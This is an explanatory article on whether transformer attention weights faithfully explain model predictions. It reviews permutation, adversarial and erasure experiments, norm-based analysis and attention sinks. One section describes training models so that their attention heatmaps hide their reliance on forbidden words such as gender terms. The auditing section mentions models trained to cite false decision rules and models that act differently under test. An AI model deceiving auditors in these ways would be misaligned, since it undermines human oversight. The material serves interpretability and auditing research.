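# Whether attention weights explain transformer behaviour, and what injecting discovered attention patterns shows

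## What are attention weights, and what would count as an explanation?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes in text and predicts something, such as the next word, a translation, or a label like "positive review". To do this, it repeatedly updates its representation of each word with information from other words. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each word draws on every other. They are easy to extract and plot, and people often present them as the reason for a model's output. Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that quite different weights can often give the same prediction. Others have since found patterns in trained models' attention weights, imposed them on a model before training it further (a procedure known as injection), and measured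 whether it performs better.

### Tokens, layers and heads

Before a transformer processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector for a position at a given layer is called that position's hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state encodes little more than the token and its place in the text. Higher up, it also contains information from other positions, because each layer combines information across the text. For example, the hidden state for the word "bank" may contain a good deal of information about the word "river" three places earlier.

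In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Attention consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own weights. The original transformer was built for translation and had eight heads in each attention block (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*).

That model had two halves of six layers each. In the encoder, which processes the source sentence, a position can attend to any other position, earlier or later. In the decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The software enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Many later models keep only one half. BERT, a 2018 Google model used mostly to classify and tag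 text, is an encoder. GPT-2 and the chatbots that followed it are decoders.

### The formula, and one row of it

Vaswani and colleagues define attention in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every position, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Q, K and V are tables whose rows are the queries, keys and values for all positions. Queries and keys are used only to compute scores. The value vector is the content a position passes on when another position attends to it.

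The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), with one row for each attending position. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products, and large dot products push the softmax into a region where training has almost no gradient. Dividing by √d counteracts this, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector (64 in the original model). The softmax then takes the exponential of each scaled dot product and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 in each row. Multiplying them by V gives each position a weighted average of the value vectors.

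Suppose one position attends to three positions, with d = 4 and dot products of 4, 2 and 0. Dividing the dot products by √4 = 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Position | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.090, 0.090) |
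| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (0.755, 0.335) |

The head's output for this position is the vector (0.755, 0.335). Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the weights, so a weight is meaningful only relative to the others in its row. The model then joins the outputs of all the heads in the layer, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the previous hidden state.

### Training, perplexity and F1

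The matrices are learned in training, starting from random numbers. Each training step runs the model on examples, computes a loss (a number that grows with the model's errors) and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model for 100,000 steps. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further, usually on a smaller set of examples for one task. The usual loss depends only on the output, so ordinary training does not reward attention weights that people can interpret.

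Experiments on attention often report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to the correct token, and lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among five tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 5. The base transformer reached 4.92 on its development set, and a version with one large head instead of eight reached 5.29.

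F1 measures performance on classification and tagging, and higher is better. It combines precision (the share of flagged items that were correct) with recall (the share of items the model should have flagged that it did flag) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72.

Both scores measure only the quality of a model's outputs. They can also conflict with other measures of quality. For example, one training technique that Vaswani and colleagues used worsened perplexity but improved the translations.

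### How a heatmap comes to look like a reason

Researchers were reading attention weights as explanations before the transformer existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added an attention mechanism to a recurrent network, an earlier design that processes a sentence word by word. They plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other and brighter squares for larger weights. In one plot, the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the bright squares matched "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European". They wrote that the grid shows which source positions "were considered more important" for each French word. But the vector at each source position already summarised the whole sentence, with a focus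 on the nearby words, so a large weight on a position was only loosely a weight on the word there.

Vaswani and colleagues more cautiously suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples in an appendix. In one, two heads in the fifth layer concentrate their weight very sharply when the attending word is "its", and the caption describes them as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", or working out what a pronoun refers to. According to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), the plots in the early translation papers inspired others to use attention maps to show which parts of an input had influenced a particular decision.

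A heatmap might show that, in one head of one layer, position 7 took 60% of its mix from position 3. Concluding that "the model answered as it did because of the third word" requires assuming that this head represents the whole model, though even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. It also requires treating the hidden state at position 3 as if it were the word at that position, and assuming that what position 7 received went on to affect the answer. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) suspect that people make this mistake partly because attention happens to produce one weight per input, which leads them to interpret the weights in terms of those inputs.

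A large attention weight from "Labradoodle" to "dog" does not show that the head has captured the relation between a kind and its category. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) uses this example and warns of a "visualization fallacy", in which readers draw that conclusion because attention plots often look linguistically sensible, even where the underlying computation has nothing to do with the relation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

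Whether such a picture counts as an explanation depends on the standard applied. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If it is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

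An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though every map misstates what drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement, because people who rate an explanation are rating how plausible it is.

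Faithfulness is hard to test directly. Researchers can inspect every number inside a transformer, but the numbers by themselves don't describe the model's reasoning in a form that an explanation can be checked against. Researchers therefore rely on proxies. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

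One workable proxy for faithfulness is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this test for the explanations that language models write about themselves. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. A faithful explanation should mention age, because it made the difference. The same idea applies to heatmaps. If a map shades "superb" darkest in a review that the model classifies as positive, then replacing "superb" should change the prediction more than replacing a pale word. Passing such a test is evidence of faithfulness, but not proof, because an explanation can predict outputs well while describing the wrong computation.

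A heatmap is also limited because it gives each word a separate score. It can be faithful only to the extent that words contribute independently, unlike those in "not bad". Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence as one of the assumptions behind heatmap explanations, without endorsing it. They expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

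Explanations also differ in scope. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. Most of the dispute over attention is about local explanation, but much of the encouraging evidence is global. For example, the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that Kevin Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that attend from verbs to their direct objects, from nouns to their determiners or from prepositions to their objects, with an accuracy above 75% on these relations. This finding describes what the heads do but doesn't explain why BERT gave any particular answer.

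### Three claims

"Attention explains the model" can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides slide between them.

The responsibility claim is that high attention weights mark the input words responsible for a prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) considered this the real question behind the dispute and judged that earlier work had left it largely unanswered. To test the claim, researchers change or delete words and check whether the output depends more on the heavily weighted ones.

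The description claim is that an attention pattern, meaning a regularity in a head's attention weights across many inputs, describes what that head does. An example is "This head attends to the preceding token." To support such a claim, researchers run many texts through the model and count how often the pattern holds, which doesn't require changing the model.

The dependence claim is that the model's behaviour depends on the pattern. Counting cannot establish this, so testing the claim requires altering the attention weights and comparing the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise distinguishes methods that only describe a model's internals from methods that test cause and effect by changing them.

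Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. For example, a head might attend to the preceding token in every text it processes. That description would be perfectly accurate, and the model may well depend on the head, failing if someone disables it. But because the weights are the same whatever the text says, they cannot indicate which words decided a particular case.

Dangal and Shakya (2026) conclude in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that the decline in average attention with distance describes the small language models they studied without driving what those models do. The decline followed a consistent curve across the models. In GPT-2, a token 50 places back receives about 90% less attention than one 5 places back. But the steepness of the curve did not predict how well a model could retrieve facts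 from earlier in a text. They also pushed attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they had thought might relay information along a sentence, but this had no measurable effect in GPT-2 or in a small Llama model. Because the curve averages over every head and layer, it could miss a few heads that matter a great deal.

### Why auditors care

The distinction matters to people who inspect models for safety. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues argue that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on being able to audit systems before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Testing outputs has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers while computing them in radically different ways, one using a robust method and the other a brittle shortcut,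 and that some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. An auditor who wants to know which kind of model they have must examine its internals, and attention weights are among the easiest of these to find.

How easily a signal can be read from a model is a poor guide to how much it helps explain the model's behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules. They gave automated auditors ten sample decisions from each model, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool. Some models had learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give no explanation and some to cite a false rule. Where explanations were missing or false, tools that trace how sensitive the output is to each input raised the auditors' accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several more elaborate methods of reading the models'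 internals gave no reliable benefit. Their results mostly reflected which fields the input contained and their values, and much less which fields decided the answer.

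## If different attention weights give the same prediction, can they explain it?

The debate that began in 2019 was mostly about recurrent networks, and researchers later applied only some of its tests to transformers. The standard model was the BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which reads a text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of weights, directly before the output, whereas the base version of BERT has 144 attention heads across 12 layers. This seems to make the BiLSTM's weights easier to read as reasons for its predictions.

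### Correlation, shuffling and search

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models to classify reviews, news and hospital records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

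They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how sharply the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is how much deleting the word changes the prediction. They ranked the words in each text by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

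On IMDB film reviews, the tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for the BiLSTM, which means the two measures put a little over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order. Tau averaged about 0.65 with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The BiLSTM's lowest values were on the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, where tau averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

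Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder caused the low values, because each BiLSTM hidden state can carry information from every word in the text. Noise could also explain them, since a long text has many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out on almost every dataset.

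The comparison assumes that gradients and leave-one-out are a decent standard. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that testing a method by its agreement with another assumes that one of them is nearly right. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison in which Neely and colleagues found only slight agreement among several standard explanation methods, including attention.

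The other two experiments changed the attention weights in a trained model but not its hidden states. In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, measured as total variation distance (TVD). TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. With two classes, it equals the change in either probability, so a move from 0.90 to 0.85 is a TVD of 0.05. Many predictions hardly changed, even where one word had held a large share of the attention. In one negative film review, the heatmap highlighted "waste", yet shuffling the weights gave a median TVD of 0.006.

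Shuffling is haphazard, so they also ran an adversarial search. For each text, an optimiser looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within a TVD of 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m), where m = (α + β) / 2

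KL(α ‖ m) is the sum, over all positions, of α × ln(α / m). The JSD is 0 for identical weights and has a maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no position has weight in both sets. The weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a JSD of 0.37. The search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. For the film review, it moved attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

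They also reported an exception in a task where the model decided from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient's record carried the code for diabetes. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and distant alternatives were hard to find. They conjectured that a few words in these records are near-certain signs of the disease, and that the prediction drops when the model doesn't attend to them. If so, the results depend heavily on whether the evidence in a text is concentrated in a few words or spread over many.

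### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusions drawn from the other two experiments. The component that computes the attention weights learns alongside the rest of the model, but the experiments overwrote those weights one text at a time, producing heatmaps that no trained model had generated. Such heatmaps are also unsurprising, because the classifier reduces an average IMDB review of 179 tokens to a single number, and a great many weightings give the same number.

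They also objected, more philosophically, that attention offers "an" explanation and nobody need claim that it offers "the" explanation. A second account of a prediction does not make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated both objections by acknowledging that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention component itself, and that a text might support several plausible explanations.

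In the first of their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the BiLSTM with equal weights on every position to see whether the tasks needed attention at all. On AG News, learned weights gave an F1 of 0.964 and equal weights gave 0.960. They set aside both news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The gap was widest on Diabetes, where learned weights gave 0.775 and equal weights gave 0.706. Altering the weights had also mattered most on that dataset. So shuffling the weights sometimes made little difference because the task barely needed attention.

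They next trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the copies had similar weights, so a distant adversarial weighting was unusual. For Diabetes records that the model labelled negative, ordinary retraining already produced very different weights. Finding such weights with an adversarial search is therefore less surprising there, but that is little help to anyone who wants to use the heatmaps, since two equally good models would highlight different words in the same record.

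To meet their own objection, they also trained complete adversarial models. Each was trained to match the original model's predictions across the whole dataset while making its attention weights differ from the original's. A coefficient, λ, set how strongly training rewarded that difference. On IMDB, one adversarial model reached an F1 of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902, with an average JSD of 0.615. On Diabetes, the same value of λ gave a JSD of 0.646 but reduced the F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Searching text by text had exaggerated how much the weights could change without affecting predictions, though for sentiment analysis they could still change a lot.

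In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed one model's weights on another. The second model was a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. It combined the words using weights fixed in advance, during both training and testing. If the weights mark useful words, they should improve its predictions. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
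|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights that model learned itself. The adversarial weights did badly on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, Anemia, to imbalanced data and a few telltale words, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the originals.

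This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on words useful for the task, but weaker evidence about how the BiLSTM reached its own predictions. On IMDB, the adversarial BiLSTM scored 0.905 with weights that gave the simple model only 0.700, so it must have relied on something else, presumably hidden states that already contained information about other words. The ordinary BiLSTM also read the whole text before setting its weights, so the weights could pass some of what it learned from context to the simple model. The simple model's gain shows that the weights contain useful information, but the BiLSTM may use that information differently. Experiments that inject attention patterns into transformers have the same limitation.

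Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for BiLSTMs on some tasks, and conceded that this should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model links inputs to outputs. They defended attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations and as something that learns a real relation between words and labels.

### Two positions with the same hidden state

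Different attention weights can give the same output when the positions they weight have the same hidden state. Suppose two positions both have hidden state h. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the attention layer outputs 0.9h + 0.1h = h. Swapping the weights also gives h. The two heatmaps highlight different words, but we can't tell from the output which weights the layer used.

Chaszczewicz reproduces a real example close to this one from Jain and Wallace. A model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and has to answer where Sandra is. Its largest attention weight falls on the second "garden". Moving that weight to the first "garden", which concerns John, barely changes the output.

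The original weights may still be an accurate account, just as a stone may have broken a window that a hammer would also have broken. The two weightings also describe different mechanisms, which can produce different outputs when an input changes. If h is 2 and someone changes the first state to 0 while keeping the weights fixed, the output falls to 0.2 under the first weighting but only to 1.8 under the second. Weights can therefore carry information about how a model would respond to a change, even when they make no difference to its current prediction.

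The toy case also supports the objection to overwriting weights. In these BiLSTMs, the attention layer computes each position's score from its hidden state, using the same learned parameters at every position. Positions with identical hidden states must get identical weights, so this model could not have produced either heatmap.

Real hidden states are rarely identical, however, and here the problem returns. Two states can differ in a way that strongly affects their scores and barely affects the final layer. The model will then put most of its weight on one of them, and the heatmap will show a strong preference that has almost nothing to do with the answer. Work on LSTMs by Mohankumar and colleagues fits this diagnosis. According to Bibal and colleagues, they trained models to keep their hidden states more distinct from one another, and the attention weights became both more faithful and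 more plausible. (Brunner and colleagues proved a related result for transformers, in which one part of the attention weights has no effect on the output.)

If different attention weights give the same prediction, we can't infer that the model gave its answer only because it attended to a particular word. The weights may still help explain the prediction, but claiming that the heavily weighted words were responsible for it requires evidence that they matter more to the output than other words do.

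### Erasing the highly weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, looked for that evidence in classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The test was lenient because the weights only had to rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers had transformed the original words.

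Serrano and Smith's first results were mildly encouraging. In models that attended over the sentences of a text, erasing the most heavily weighted sentence usually altered the output more than erasing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class. They suggest this is because texts are often redundant. For example, several sentences in a question may each make clear that it is about sport, so the model can still classify it when one is erased.

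They then erased items in order of importance until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures, and the comparison is fair because every ranking is tested on the same redundant text. They mainly compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, meaning how sharply the decision responded to each attention weight. In all 16 models they tested whose encoders mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking changed the class with fewer erasures in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking still often needed fewer erasures than a random order.

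The result changed when Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, so that no mixing took place before the attention layer. Attention then ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better, and erasing far fewer items was enough to change the class. Jain and Wallace likewise found higher correlations with their simple encoder. In both sets of experiments, much of attention's weakness as an explanation comes from mixing before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which seems a fair reading of their numbers, though they tested only classifiers and only the final attention layer.

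### Training a model to hide what it uses

A developer might want the heatmap to mislead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to perform a task while keeping attention away from a list of forbidden words. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = −λ ln(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when A is zero, reaches 0.69λ when A is one half, and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

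One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so words such as "she" and "Mr" helped predict the occupation. A BiLSTM trained normally was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention on gender words. Without access to those words, its accuracy fell to 93.3%. After training with the penalty, it put only 0.08% of its attention on gender words but was again 96.4% accurate, so it was evidently still using them.

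A gap of three percentage points is small, but a synthetic task gives clearer evidence of the same point. When a recurrent network reverses a sequence, each output word has exactly one correct source. An ordinary model put 94.1% of its attention on that source. A penalised model put 0.01% there and was still 99.8% accurate, while a model with equal attention weights was 88.1% accurate.

Pruthi and colleagues traced some of the workarounds. They took a penalised BiLSTM that identified a person's gender from pronouns and set its remaining attention to the pronouns to zero. It still got over 99% of cases right, because neighbouring hidden states had picked up the information. A model with no encoder cannot pass information between words, so the same change cut its accuracy to about 50%. During training, that model had enlarged the pronouns' vectors so that they affected the prediction even with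 tiny attention weights. On some of the synthetic tasks, models learned to attend one or two positions away from the correct word.

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) also trained adversarial BiLSTMs, and measured how much information each hidden state carried about the output. Their result was more favourable to attention, which still tracked the most informative states even in the manipulated models. This can be true even when the weights are displaced. If a neighbouring word's hidden state has absorbed a word's information, a large weight on the neighbour picks out an informative state but not the word the information came from.

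The penalty did not always work. On film reviews padded with an irrelevant sentence, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these experiments don't show that ordinary heatmaps mislead. But they do answer the objection that nobody had produced a model with misleading weights of its own. Such models are a serious problem for an auditor who has to rely on a model supplied by someone else, because the heatmap can show nothing suspicious while the model uses the words it appears to ignore.

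### What people make of the heatmaps

Pruthi and colleagues showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. With ordinary attention weights, the students answered yes for 66% of the predictions. With the penalised weights, they answered yes for none, although both models relied on gender. They rated the misleading highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, slightly below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly and the difference in their answers was large.

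The students also saw weights from the kind of adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained. These hid the role of gender equally well, but they mostly concentrated attention on one uninformative word, and the students gave them a trust rating of 1.00. The penalised weights stayed on words like "medicine", which made them more believable and therefore more dangerous.

Other studies confirm that people find ordinary attention heatmaps sensible. Bibal and colleagues describe one in which judges looked at the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 samples and largely agreed on whether they were relevant. In another, people highlighted the words they considered important, and the weights of bidirectional recurrent networks matched their choices fairly well. In an eye-tracking study, LSTMs and convolutional networks performed worse the more their attention differed from human readers',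 but XLNet, a transformer, showed no such pattern. These studies all measure plausibility, which guarantees little, as the students' mistakes show.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, recruited 180 people and found that highlighted images did not improve their trust in an image classifier or their ability to predict its mistakes. But the highlights came from saliency methods applied to a convolutional network, which has no attention weights of the kind discussed here. The study is evidence against using highlights to inform people, whatever method produces them.

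### Repeating the tests on transformers

Pruthi and colleagues included BERT in their original experiments. They blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer, so only the special token that BERT uses for classification could draw on both groups. They then penalised that token's attention to the forbidden words. On the biographies, its average attention to gender words fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. A BERT that never saw those words reached 95.0%. The blocking makes this BERT unusual, but an unrestricted one would have had more routes for hiding the information.

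The permutation result may not carry over easily to transformers. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues argued in 2019 that attention over a single text in a recurrent classifier works like a simple gate, so altering its weights has little effect. In networks built on self-attention, however, altering the learned weights significantly worsened performance. This supports the claim that transformers depend on their attention weights, but it doesn't show whether the largest weights mark the words responsible for a given answer.

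Recent work on large language models has tested that more directly, with experiments much like the erasures of 2019. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In each head, they scored every token by the average attention it received from later positions, then erased the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens and measured the change in perplexity. They excluded attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention but contribute little content, because erasing them damages a model for other reasons. If a score is good, erasing the highest-scoring tokens should do a lot of damage and erasing the lowest-scoring ones should do little. Raw attention weights did worst of the four scores they compared.

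The three better scores all multiply the attention weight by some property of the value vectors, so the finding is that attention weights are incomplete, not worthless. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in the best score among tokens after the first, but under 6% when the first token was included.

Processing the weights differently can also help. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored input tokens by how consistently they received the maximum attention across a decoder's layers. This method was about as faithful as more complex ones, and it used 22% less graphics memory and took 30% less time. Attention evidently contains usable information about which inputs matter, even in large transformers, although a raw heatmap from one head is a poor way to extract it. For the importance of the heads themselves, *Interpreting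 Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites work by Michel and colleagues in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task.

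## What do attention weights leave out of a transformer's computation?

An attention weight sets only how much of a position's value vector goes into a head's output, so its effect also depends on the vector itself, as Cunningham and Cirone's erasure test suggested. The rest of the model may then amplify that output, leave it unused or combine it with information that did not pass through that head.

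### A large weight on a short vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote a head's output as a sum with one term for each position it attends to:

output at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and xⱼ is the hidden state at j. The function f multiplies xⱼ by the head's value matrix W_V, adds a constant vector b_V, and multiplies the result by the head's part of the output matrix W_O. They measured each position's contribution by the length of αᵢⱼf(xⱼ). A weight of 0.9 contributes 0.09 if f(xⱼ) has length 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.5 if f(xⱼ) has length 5, more than five times as much.

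They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The standard deviation of the lengths of f(x) averaged 22% of their mean, and in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. If the lengths had all been equal, the weights alone would have given the right ranking.

The variation was also systematic. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage, and many heads give it very large weights. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mostly through the value vectors, which a heatmap of weights does not show.

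Vector length is also an imperfect measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel when summed, yet each counts as a large contribution. Even so, in a German-to-English translation model, vector lengths matched source words to their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

### Attention sinks

Kevin Clark and colleagues had already noticed that changing BERT's attention to the separator hardly affected its predictions. They suggested that a head attends there when the text contains nothing relevant to the head's function. A head's weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but putting its weight on a position with a short value vector has nearly the same effect. The small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this account.

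In decoders, this spare attention usually goes to the first token, which is often a marker that opens every text. Xiao and colleagues named such positions attention sinks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the first token sometimes receives 20–50% of all attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it received almost 80% in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. By a separate measure, about 80% of that model's heads formed strong sinks.

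They also examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that has two modes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest. The head therefore changes the hidden state a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the marker, although a heatmap would show a large weight in both cases.

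The first token is a convenient place for a sink in a decoder because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later position can attend to it and no other token can alter its hidden state. But in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over repeated passes and can attend in both directions, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sinks move between passes and often fall on blanks or placeholder tokens. The sink is consistently the token with the smallest norm, which suggests that carrying little content matters more than coming first.

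Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each layer averages information across positions, and too much averaging would make the hidden states hard to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the opening marker. Removing the marker may also have made the input unfamiliar to the model, so this test alone is not decisive. But they also confirmed their theory's predictions that sinks are stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

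A sink also depends on what earlier layers have done. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that hidden states change in a characteristic way two to three layers before a sink appears. They edited the hidden states after a layer had computed its attention, and compared the results with those of random edits of the same size. The targeted edits weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. These effects were small, but they are evidence that the hidden states help cause the sink.

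Researchers disagree about whether attention sinks carry information. According to a recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink holds structured information about the whole input and influences the output. A large weight on the first token is poor evidence that the token mattered, but its contribution isn't necessarily zero. If it is close to zero, a fixed pattern should be able to replace a head that puts most of its weight there, with little loss in performance.

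### Different weights, identical output

A head can produce exactly the same output from different attention weights, even when no two positions have the same value vector. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* for inputs with more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions.

Take one attending position in a text of n tokens. Write its weights as a row a with n entries, and stack the transformed value vectors as the rows of a table T. The head's output is aT. Now add a change e to the weights. The new weights must meet three conditions:

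1. The output stays the same, so eT = 0. If the value vectors have d entries, this amounts to at most d independent equations.
2. The weights still sum to 1, so the entries of e sum to 0. This adds one equation.
3. No weight becomes negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so any sufficiently small change satisfies this.

The n unknown weights satisfy at most d + 1 equations, so they can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. With n = 512 tokens and d = 64 entries, there are at least 447 such directions.

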